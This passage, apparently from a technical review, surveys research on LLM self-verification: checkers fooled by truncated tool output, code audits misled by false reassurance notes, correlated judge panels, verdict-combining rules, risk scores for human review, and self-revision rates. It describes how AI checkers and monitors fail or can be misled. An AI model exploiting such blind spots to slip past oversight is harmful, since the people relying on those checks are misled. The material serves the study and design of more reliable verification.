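A checker gets only the text that a search or other tool returns, and that text may leave out something important. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive had 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". When an answer stated that the archive had exactly 20 such documents, a checker compared the answer with this output and accepted it.

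Jeffries gave three checkers 30 false answers based on tool output that left out the fact that a search was limited, a list was cut off or a page number was estimated. All three checkers accepted every answer. When the output included the missing information, they rejected every answer. Only the wording of the output changed between the two tests, not the tool's results or the answers.

The checkers' mistake was understandable, because nothing in the original output contradicted the answers. A further test used 46 false answers that models had actually written. The table has the share of verdicts that accepted them:

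| Question to the checker | Tool output only | With the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported by the output? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the checker whether the answer was correct made no useful difference until it had the facts. Adding the facts was only partly effective when the checker was still asked whether the documents supported the answer. This matters for the factual criterion because it is easy to treat "supported by the documents" and "true" as the same test.

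Models also used a document's number as if it were the number of a scanned page, and better wording barely helped. Jeffries recommends having software enforce the distinction between the two numbers.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied errors that the checker could have caught. They asked models whether pieces of code had security flaws, and supplied notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were false reassurances that a safety check existed, and others were false warnings that one was missing. The code was in the prompt, so the models could check either kind of note against it.

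The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when given true notes and 64% when given false reassurances about the same code. When it was given false warnings about code without the flaw, its accuracy on that code rose from 67% to 79%. The likely reason is that a warning leads the model to search for the supposedly missing check, which it then finds, while a reassurance leads it to stop searching. False reassurances also significantly reduced detection for four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the eleven model setups tested.

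Deepseek-chat could have caught most of the false reassurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each note in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances, about the same share as for false warnings. But during the ordinary audits, it disputed a false reassurance in only about 28% of its answers, compared with 80% for false warnings.

Telling the model to treat reassurances as unverified claims produced an 18-point gain at first, but on new code the gain was small enough to be chance. Using a separate call to check the notes against the code, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the model's accuracy from 54% to 66% when it was given false reassurances. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

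A separate call, made before the comparison step, should check tool results that support the draft at least as carefully as those that contradict it. That call needs the underlying source, because the tool's summary doesn't show what it left out. It shouldn't automatically delete warnings, since deepseek-chat also refuted 45% of the *true* ones. Tool output should also state what the tool searched, whether it cut off the results and which values are estimates. For the tenant's deposit, "No exceptions found" could lead a checker to pass a wrong answer, while "No exceptions in the first ten results; 240 results not read" shows that the question is still open.

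## Combining the verdicts

Once the checks are done, a draft may have passed on ten criteria and failed on one. Either the draft is wrong or that one check is a false alarm. Four common rules turn such a set of verdicts into a decision:

- Any failure rejects: a single fault is enough.
- Majority vote: the draft fails only if more than half of the checks fault it.
- Weighted sum: each fault adds a weight, larger for more reliable checks, and the draft fails if the total exceeds a threshold.
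- A model decides: a further call reads all the verdicts and makes an overall judgement, as in MPVStance.

Majority voting works best when every voter answers the same question, but the checks for facts, reasoning and context each look for a different kind of error. Even if all three checks were perfect, the earlier draft "July is summer in Canberra, so pack light clothes" would fail only the factual check, so a majority vote would accept it. The same would happen to the drafts with the bad inference and the wrong city. Rejecting any draft that fails at least one check would catch all three.

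### The arithmetic for eleven checks

The drawback of rejecting on any failure is false alarms. Suppose that eleven checks each fault 5% of correct answers, independently of one another. The share of correct answers that at least one check faults is

1 − 0.95¹¹ = 0.43.

So this rule would reject 43% of correct answers. Requiring more faults reduces the false alarms but lets more errors through. The table assumes that each check also misses a wrong answer half the time, again independently:

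| Faults needed to reject | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 6 (a majority) | Under 0.001% | 50% |

If 11 independent checks each catch half of the errors, a majority vote among them also catches only half. If each check caught 30%, a majority vote would catch 8%, while rejecting an answer whenever any check fails it would catch 98%.

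Requiring two faults looks like a good compromise here, but only for errors that several criteria can detect. The draft about summer in Canberra would still pass.

A designer could instead run each check three times, take the majority verdict on each criterion, and reject the answer if it fails any criterion. If errors were independent across runs, this would reduce false alarms from 43% to about 8%. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes across runs, so the real improvement would be smaller.

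A weighted sum can handle checks of unequal quality. If a check faults 50% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a fault multiplies the odds that the draft is wrong by 10. If a noisier check also faults 50% of wrong answers but 20% of right ones, the factor is 2.5. When each check's weight is the logarithm of its factor, adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying the factors, so one fault from the better check counts for more than two from noisy ones (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25). The designer needs a set of answers already known to be right or wrong to estimate these rates, and the multiplication is valid only if the checks err independently.

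### When the checks make the same mistake

The 0.05% in the table holds only if the eleven checks are independent. If they all rely on the same misreading of the tweet, they pass or fail together, and the miss rate is 50%, the same as for a single check. This is a real possibility in self-verification.

Even different models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the nine were worth:

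n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of 1,000 items, φ was 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 votes.

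Weighting the votes by accuracy hardly helped. The weighted vote was correct 72.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority and 71.8% for the best single model. On a second collection, the best single model got 84.2% and the majority 77.7%.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models correlated votes by letting the error rate vary from item to item (following a beta distribution). Applying that model to the eleven checks, with Kohli's correlation of 0.39, gives the middle row below. All three rows assume that any failure rejects. The last column also assumes that 75% of drafts are right to begin with:

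| Errors of the eleven checks | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers passed | Chance that an answer with no faults is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43% | 0.05% | 99.97% |
| Correlated at 0.39 | 17% | 11% | 96% |
| Identical | 5% | 50% | 85% |

The 99.97% comes from multiplying odds, as in *Odds Law* (2026). The odds start at 3 to 1, and each independent pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Eleven independent passes give odds of about 3,500 to 1, but eleven identical passes count as one and give only 5.7 to 1. MPVStance's eleven checks therefore give less protection than eleven independent ones would, possibly much less. Nobody has measured the correlation between them. Using one model for all the checks should raise it, and asking different questions should lower it.

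Panels of different models can still be worthwhile. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), panels of three different models had 37% less bias than the average single judge in rating sentiment and 35% less in rating toxicity. But in *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge majority beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. A panel is probably most useful when nobody knows which judge is best.

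### Strict rules in practice

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested "any failure rejects" on mathematical proofs. In the best version, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. On 300 competition proofs, a single ordinary check by GPT-5-mini passed 92% of the correct proofs and caught about 68% of the flawed ones (calculated from the reported F1). The stricter procedure passed 86% and caught 84%. Part of the gain may come from reading smaller pieces, but repeating the check of the whole proof and rejecting on any failure also helped. Majority voting made almost no difference.

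Many apparent false alarms pointed to real errors that the human graders had missed. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but the graders had marked correct. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine and a minor error in another nine. But 18 of 20 objections from the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B were nonsense. So this rule suits a checker whose objections are usually sound, while a weak checker would reject too many good answers.

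Rejecting an answer when only a minority of the models object can also work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on students' faulty programs. Individual models typically passed more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four models objected caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback.

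That is an improvement, but it still misses more than two-thirds of the errors. If the models had erred independently and each had caught a quarter of the invalid feedback, at least four would have objected to about 48% of it. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, and another task would probably need a different threshold.

### Adding votes from separate aspects

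Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, come closest to testing a sum of verdicts on separate criteria. They built 20 checkers from two models, Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Each looks at one aspect of an answer, such as mathematical correctness, logic or facts, in a particular way, for example by going through it step by step. A checker votes 1 to approve and 0 to reject, and an answer's score is the average:

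score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

The system generates 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. On competition math, this raised Gemini-1.5-Flash's accuracy from 52.7% for a single answer to 66.0%. Choosing the most common of the 16 answers, with no checkers, gave 59.0%. For the stronger GPT-4o, the checkers raised accuracy from 68.3% to 76.3%, but choosing the most common answer did slightly better, at 77.3%.

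The gains were smaller when the same model wrote and checked the answers:

| Model and test | Single answer | Most common of 16 | Chosen by its own checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, math | 52.7% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, general knowledge | 59.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, math | 69.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, general knowledge | 62.3% | 63.7% | 65.7% |

Across these and two smaller tests of science and coding, self-verification beat choosing the most common answer by an average of only 0.4 points. Most of the improvement over a single answer could therefore have come from generating 16 answers and comparing them.

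In seven of eight comparisons, using different checkers did better than asking the best one repeatedly, usually by 3 points or less. A subset of checkers chosen for each subject did better than all 20 in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. This may be because irrelevant checks can count as votes in favor. In an example from the paper, a checker for unit conversions approved a wrong solution because the problem had no units to convert.

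Irrelevant criteria matter less when choosing among several answers, because each criterion tends to produce the same vote for every answer. When there is only one draft, the extra approvals can push it over the threshold. A designer who sums votes should therefore let checks return "not applicable" and leave those results out of the total.

### A model that reads all the verdicts

Using another model call to combine the verdicts can preserve information that is lost by only counting the faults. The model can identify a decisive fault, a trivial objection, or three faults that are the same complaint in different words.

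*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking mathematical proofs. A model divides a proof into self-contained parts and checks each one. A final model call then reads all the error reports, along with instructions on how strict to be, and gives the verdict. The same reports can lead to rejection when the proof is being checked for publication but not in a casual review, where a typo may not matter. Without this final call, the method had a worse trade-off between finding errors and avoiding false alarms.

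Barkallah and colleagues also run the whole procedure up to eight times and count an error if any run reports it. A designer can thus use a model's judgement within each run and a strict rule across runs. More runs find more errors but raise more false alarms.

MPVStance gives its model less guidance. The calls that revise the draft and choose the label receive all eleven answers, but neither equation specifies how strict to be. Removing the comparison and revision steps lowered Mistral's F1 on VAST from 83.1 to 81.9 and its SemEval-2016 average by 2.3 points. But the call that chose the label presumably still read all the question-answer pairs, so the test doesn't show whether a model combines them better than a vote would. Zhang and colleagues didn't try the other rules.

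The main disadvantage is that nobody can calculate the false alarm rate in advance, unlike the rate for a count when the individual rates are known. The deciding call may also ignore good evidence or follow bad evidence, as MPVStance's later calls apparently did when the questions were unrelated to the task.

### B-CARE: comparing the evidence for each label

B-CARE leaves another model's label alone and estimates how likely it is to be wrong. Its blind checker, Llama-3.3-70B, grades the evidence for each possible stance:

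- 0: no evidence
- 1: weak or ambiguous evidence
- 2: moderate evidence
- 3: strong, direct evidence

The risk score compares the predicted label with its strongest rival:

risk = highest grade among the other labels − grade of the predicted label

Suppose the checker gives the climate tweet these invented grades: 1 for "favor", 2 for "against" and 1 for "neutral". If a model predicted "neutral", the risk is 2 − 1 = 1, and if it predicted "against", the risk is 1 − 2 = −1. The risk can range from −3 to 3, and a positive value means the checker found more evidence for another label. Because the grades don't depend on the prediction, the same grades can be used for any number of models.

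Sabbaghan and Caragea tested B-CARE on 5,206 texts from four collections, with labels from three models, giving 12 combinations of collection and model. Their main measure is AUROC (the AUC described earlier), which here is the chance that a random wrong label gets a higher risk score than a random correct one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two wrong labels score 2 and −1, and two correct ones score −1 and −3, three of the four pairs are in the right order and one is tied, so AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. Random ordering would give an average AUROC of 0.5.

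| Ranking method | Mean AUROC | Share of errors in the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| B-CARE | 0.735 | 41.1% |
| B-CARE, but the checker sees the predicted label | 0.710 | 39.1% |
| The predicting model's own confidence | 0.719 | 37.5% |
| Same grades, reduced to agree or disagree | 0.654 | 38.5% |
| The predicting model grades the evidence itself | 0.638 | 32.9% |

Hiding the prediction improved AUROC in all 12 combinations, but only by 0.024 on average. Seven of the 12 differences were statistically significant on their own. Keeping the grades mattered more, since reducing them to whether the predicted label alone had the highest grade lowered AUROC by 0.08. This suggests that pass/fail verdicts lose useful information.

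However, B-CARE barely beats plain confidence, the probability that the predicting model assigns to its most likely label. B-CARE was significantly better in four of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in four. Confidence needs no second model, so it is the obvious method to try first if the probabilities are available. When the predicting model graded the evidence itself, the result was clearly worse than its plain confidence. This is discouraging for self-verification, although the three predicting models are also much smaller than Llama-3.3-70B.

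B-CARE and predictive entropy catch partly different errors. Predictive entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across the labels. Averaging the two rankings raised AUROC to 0.760, but the average did worse than B-CARE alone for all three models on SemEval-2016, so a designer should test it on the task at hand.

B-CARE also produces many ties because it has only seven possible scores. In a follow-up run on four collections, about half of the tweets about COVID-19 had the lowest possible risk, so the score could not rank them against each other. Across all four collections, ranking by the checker's probability for the predicted label did as well as ranking by its grades (0.761 and 0.760). The benefit may therefore come mostly from the second model's opinion rather than the grading scheme.

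### Sending doubtful cases to a person

When people can review only some of the answers, a risk score lets them start with the riskiest. Of Phi-4's labels for 1,249 SemEval-2016 texts, the 250 that B-CARE rated riskiest contained 211 of the 460 errors, compared with 140 for predictive entropy. This was one of B-CARE's better results. For Gemma 3's labels on the COVID-19 tweets, the 160 that B-CARE rated riskiest contained 97 errors, compared with 109 for entropy. Sabbaghan and Caragea didn't test how many of these errors human reviewers would correct.

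With pass/fail verdicts, disagreement can be used to choose which cases a person reviews. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) allows a "no consensus" outcome when too few votes agree. Raising the required level of agreement gives fewer wrong answers but leaves more cases undecided. In Kohli's main experiment, at least one judge disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and these contained about 90% of the majority vote's errors. A person would still have to read all 681 to find those errors.

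Reviewing only the closest votes costs less. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for how often a majority is wrong:

error = q + (1 − 2q) / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵐ)

Here m is the winning margin, p is each voter's usual error rate, and q is the chance of a shared failure, during which each voter's error rate is 1 − p. If p is 20% and q is 5%, a majority with a margin of one vote is wrong 23% of the time. A margin of three lowers this to 6.4%, and a margin of nine lowers it to 5.0%. A limited number of reviews is therefore best used on close votes, but no margin brings the error rate below q.

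*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) adds that an average measure of independence, such as Kohli's, can miss the value of a new source of evidence that helps mainly in close votes. A reviewer or tool that looks weak on average might still be worth using as a tiebreaker.

None of these methods flags a case for human review when every check makes the same mistake, because the case looks safe. To find such cases, a person also has to read a random sample of the answers that passed every check. If 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, as in Kohli's experiment, a sample of 100 would contain about nine errors, enough to reveal the problem.

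## Deciding whether to change the answer

Having a model revise the answers it judges wrong is worthwhile only if this corrects more answers than it makes wrong. The model may have misjudged a correct answer, and even if the answer is wrong, the model may replace it with another wrong one.

### Noticing, locating and repairing an error

To correct its own answer, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 fairly complex school math problems, then showed each model its own wrong solutions. When asked whether the solution was correct, GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%. When asked to check and fix the solution, they corrected almost the same share, 27% and 29%. Claude probably fixed many errors just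 by solving the problem again. (Li didn't test how often the models faulted right solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a habit of finding fault.)

Language models often fail to correct an answer even when told it is wrong. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, told five models which of their answers to four-option math questions were wrong, without revealing the right ones. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, GPT-4o 33%, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B about 17% each. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed at random among the other three would have corrected about 33%. Mistral and Llama did worse, probably because they often repeated an answer they had just been told was wrong.

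Locating the mistake matters most in long reasoning. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight models write their reasoning in separate steps, find the first bad step in a wrong solution, and continue from just before it. A restart was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when the text the model kept contained no error. Models found such a restart point 65.5% of the time when they could give a step number, but only 47.5% of the time when they had to quote the mistake from an undivided block of text. (The reference for where the first error lay was a vote among three Claude models, which all agreed in 68% of cases.)

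A bad guess about where an error is can do more harm than no guess. In Li's experiment, adding the model's own guess to the prompt lowered the correction rate from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude. DeepSeek corrected eight of its 30 errors with these hints and five without, which contradicts Li's conclusion that the hints hurt all three models. In a stance label, the error should be easier to locate, because the draft makes only one main claim.

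### The net effect of revision

Whether revision helps depends on two rates and the starting accuracy. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If A is the initial accuracy, then 1 − A is the share of answers that revision could fix, and A is the share that it could break, so

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate.

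This accounting is exact, as Reitich explains in *Correction and Corruption* (2026), provided that the questions and the marking stay the same.

Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the counts for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 2,762 | 159 |
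| Wrong at first | 122 | 227 |

The model got 2,921 questions right at first, or 89.3%. It recovered 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35.0%) and broke 159 of its 2,921 right ones (5.4%). The change is therefore

0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054 = −0.011,

a loss of 1.1 percentage points. A wrong answer was more than six times as likely to get fixed as a right answer was to get broken, but there were more than eight times as many right answers.

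Setting the change to zero gives the harm rate at which revision breaks even:

break-even harm rate = recovery rate × (1 − A) / A.

For Llama this is 0.350 × 0.107 / 0.893, or about 4.2%, and its actual rate of 5.4% was too high. If the recovery rate stays at 35%, the limit becomes much stricter as the model improves:

| Initial accuracy | Break-even harm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35% |
| 75% | 11.7% |
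| 89.3% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 0.35% |

If a model's answers are 95% accurate, revision lowers accuracy when it makes more than 1 in 19 (5.3%) of the right answers wrong, even if it fixes every wrong one. Better models presumably break fewer right answers, but the share they break has to fall about as fast as their error rate to keep the same ratio of fixed to broken answers.

The opposite happens when most of a model's first answers are wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B had the same 35.0% recovery rate and a much worse harm rate of 19.1%. Its accuracy still rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, because it had few correct answers to lose. A large gain from revision can therefore just mean that the first answers were poor.

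### The 2023 result and what later work changed

The best-known evidence against self-correction is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Earlier papers had reported large gains from having models review their own answers. Huang and colleagues noticed that some of these papers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. This sets the harm rate to zero, but a real user could do the same only if they already knew the answers.

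They ran the same procedure with and without this protection. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. The table has the percentage of right answers:

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, right answers protected | Revised once, no protection | Revised twice, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
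| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

When nothing stopped the models from changing correct answers, every revised score was lower than the first. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on the commonsense questions probably has to do with their multiple-choice format. The wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems with the right answer can push it towards another option. Rewording the review prompt didn't produce a gain for GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2 either.

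Huang and colleagues didn't report recovery and harm rates for GPT-4, but Reitich calculates limits on them from the totals. On the math sample, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so it must have changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones. With right answers protected from change, it reached 195, so it recovered exactly four of the nine. If it also recovered four without protection, it made 12 right answers wrong, a harm rate of 6.3% compared with a break-even rate of 2.1%.

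Some of the earlier gains also came from weak first prompts. In an earlier paper, revision had raised the score from 44% to 67% on a task that involved writing text with a list of required concepts. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first prompt, the score was 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after.

Later work has narrowed this conclusion but not overturned it. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concludes that self-correction works when the model gets reliable outside feedback, has had large-scale training in self-correction, or is doing a task unusually suited to it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five newer models and found gains overall, most clearly on logic puzzles whose answers are easy to check.

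Harm rates can still be high on difficult questions. When Stav and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 16% of its wrong answers (calculated from the reported shares). Its accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 35.4%, because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. Many of the right answers it gave up may have been lucky guesses. On Tao and colleagues' math questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1%, a much smaller loss than GPT-3.5's on the commonsense questions, but there was no gain to justify the extra call.

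### Revising with 29 open models

Tianzhu Zhang's study has the broadest recent data, covering 82 combinations of model and test. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

These counts don't reflect the size of each loss, so they can make revision look worse or better than it is. Twelve of the 20 losses on BoolQ were smaller than one percentage point. The largest was Devstral 2's fall from 91.4% to 30.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions. This is probably because many of its revised answers were in a format that the scoring software couldn't read, and unreadable answers count as wrong.

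The same problem can create false gains. Llama-3.1-8B's initial 17.4% on GSM8K is suspiciously low, given that Llama 2 got 62% on a sample of the same test in Huang and colleagues' experiments. If the software couldn't read many of the first answers, revision gave the model a second chance to write them in a form it could read.

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated changes in accuracy on questions where the original and revised answers were both readable from changes that arose because only one was. In 12 combinations of model and task with a meaningful share of unreadable answers, readability had the larger effect. For two very large models, revision appeared to raise accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but the net change on questions with two readable answers was zero. Anyone measuring recovery and harm rates should therefore count unreadable answers separately.

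The wording of the revision prompt also affects accuracy. Tianzhu Zhang gave 11 models the same BoolQ questions and first answers with five different instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. Average accuracy fell with all five, but it fell least with a neutral instruction to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Stronger encouragement to change the answer led models to correct some additional wrong answers, but to change even more right answers to wrong ones. This is a concern for MPVStance because most of its comparison prompts tell the model to find discrepancies.

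### Revising only some answers

A system doesn't have to revise every answer. Chen and colleagues extend the formula to a rule that sends only some of them for revision:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × T × recovery rate − A × F × harm rate.

T is the share of wrong answers that the rule sends for revision, and F is the share of right ones. The recovery and harm rates now apply only to the answers sent. If Llama-3.1-70B's rates on BoolQ were the same for those answers, a rule would break even if it sent wrong answers 1.3 times as often as right ones. At 95% accuracy, it would have to send them about 3 times as often. So a model doesn't need to be very good at detecting errors for selective revision to help, although a rule that only just breaks even isn't worth the extra computation.

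Tianzhu Zhang trained small classifiers to make this decision from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. The results varied a lot:

| Model and test | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
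| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The rule turned a loss into a gain for Qwen2.5-7B, but it blocked all of the large gain Qwen3-Coder would have got from revising every answer. A rule can fail like this because predicting that an answer is wrong is different from predicting that revision will fix it. Training the rule also requires questions with known answers. The successes may be somewhat overstated, because the study couldn't confirm that every rule was tested on different questions from those used to develop it.

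Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic. Among the models they tested with up to 12 billion parameters, the smallest made many errors but could not identify them. The larger ones had better signals of error, but revision changed so few of their answers that there was little to gain. Only one combination of model and task was marginally promising, and its gain on new questions was negligible.

### Repeated rounds

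If one round of revision helps, it is natural to try more. The formula gives a rough idea of what to expect. Accuracy stops changing when revision fixes and breaks the same number of answers, which happens at

L = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if both rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards L wherever it starts. After t rounds it is

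L + (1 − recovery rate − harm rate)ᵗ × (A − L).

For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, the limit L is 86.5%. The formula predicts that its accuracy would fall from 89.3% to 88.2% after one round and 87.5% after two, and keep falling towards 86.5%. It predicts improvement for any model that starts below its own L. Yang and colleagues tested eight models over up to five rounds, and the results closely matched their predictions. In each round, they only repeated the question and showed the model its latest answer.

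The rates may change from round to round in a procedure that repeats until the checker accepts the answer. Samanta and colleagues tested such a loop, in which answers that the model judged wrong went back for correction. Over the rounds, models flagged a growing share of the wrong answers but also rejected far more of the right ones. Part of this is probably selection, because later rounds include only questions on which the checker has already objected. Whatever the cause, an objection in a late round is weaker evidence of an error than one in the first round.

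Even so, this loop corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and made only 3.9% of initially right ones wrong. At those rates, revision would raise accuracy for a model whose initial accuracy is below about 73% and lower it for a model above that. The figures are averages over eight models and six tests, so the cut-off could be quite different for any particular model.

Other evidence on later rounds is mixed. Tao and colleagues ran up to five rounds on their math questions, and almost all of any gain came in the first. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that later rounds kept correcting wrong answers and made few right answers wrong. Its main measure was the majority answer among several parallel attempts, which may have kept individual bad revisions from affecting the result. For a single draft, one round seems like a sensible default unless a test on similar questions shows that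 a second one helps.

### Revising a judgement

Most of these experiments use questions with one provably right answer. Stance detection is less clear-cut, and the closest comparison is Tao and colleagues' test with 908 movie reviews. Models predicted each review's rating from 1 to 10, then saw an earlier rating with its explanation and could agree or disagree. Error was the average squared difference from the true rating.

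All five models did 5% to 29% worse when they revised their own ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first ratings were the best of the five, but its error rose the most, from 1.59 to 2.06. Across ten repeated runs, every model did significantly worse when it saw its earlier rating than when it rated the review afresh. Non-expert crowdworkers improved by an average of 18% when they revised, but their first ratings were worse than the models', and their final error of 2.00 was similar to the models'.

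The models were bad at telling which of their ratings needed to change. They changed wrong ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as right ones. On the math questions the ratio was between 3 and 21, yet accuracy barely changed. This is because changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer to a random other option makes it right only a third of the time when there are four options. A model with 80% accuracy would then have to change wrong answers 12 times as often as right ones to break even, so even a fairly good ability to notice errors may not improve accuracy.

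Tao and colleagues suggest that revision pulls ratings towards the model's defaults, losing details that the first reading had picked up. The prompt also contributed. A more neutral version, which told the model to change the rating only if it could identify a specific error, led to far fewer revisions and reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

This matters for stance detection because a stance label is also a judgement about what a writer meant. A model that correctly labels the climate tweet "against" could change the label to "neutral" on a second look because the tweet acknowledges the scientists. The comparison is imperfect, since stance detection has three labels rather than ten ratings, and MPVStance gives its model answers to specific questions rather than a general prompt to reconsider.

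MPVStance's revision probably corrects more labels than it makes wrong, since removing the comparison and revision steps lowered Mistral's F1 on VAST by 1.2 points. If accuracy changes by about as much as F1, that is a net gain of about 36 correct labels out of 3,006 in the test set. Revision could produce that gain by correcting 36 labels and making none wrong, or by correcting 236 and making 200 wrong. The MPVStance paper reports neither rate, but publishing the labels before and after revision would show both without new experiments.

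### Do weaker models correct themselves more often?

Li argues that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors. DeepSeek solved 94% of the math problems and corrected 17% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 27%, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and corrected 29%. Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often came from misunderstanding the problem or from bad logic.

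This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so its true correction rate could be from 6% to 35%, which includes both other models' results. The models also classified their own errors, which they may be bad at. Tao and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When they told models which answers were wrong, the two models with the best first answers had the highest recovery rates.

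Li also ran up to three rounds of revision, which corrected 68% of GPT-3.5's errors and 61% of Claude's, but only 20% of DeepSeek's. The experiment included only wrong answers, so it can't show how many right answers the same revision process would have made wrong.

Strong models have less to gain from revision even if Li is wrong about recovery rates. At the measured rates, one round of revision would help GPT-3.5 as long as it turned fewer than 13.6% of its right answers into wrong ones. The limit for DeepSeek would be about 1.1%, mostly because its initial accuracy is higher.

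### Keep, revise or abstain

Keeping the draft is a reasonable default when the model is usually right and the check found nothing specific. A designer can tell the model in the prompt to keep its answer unless it can name a concrete contradiction. But this default can be so strong that the check corrects nothing. When Tianzhu Zhang used a similar instruction with OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K, the model had 533 right answers both before and after the check, with no wrong answers corrected and no right answers lost.

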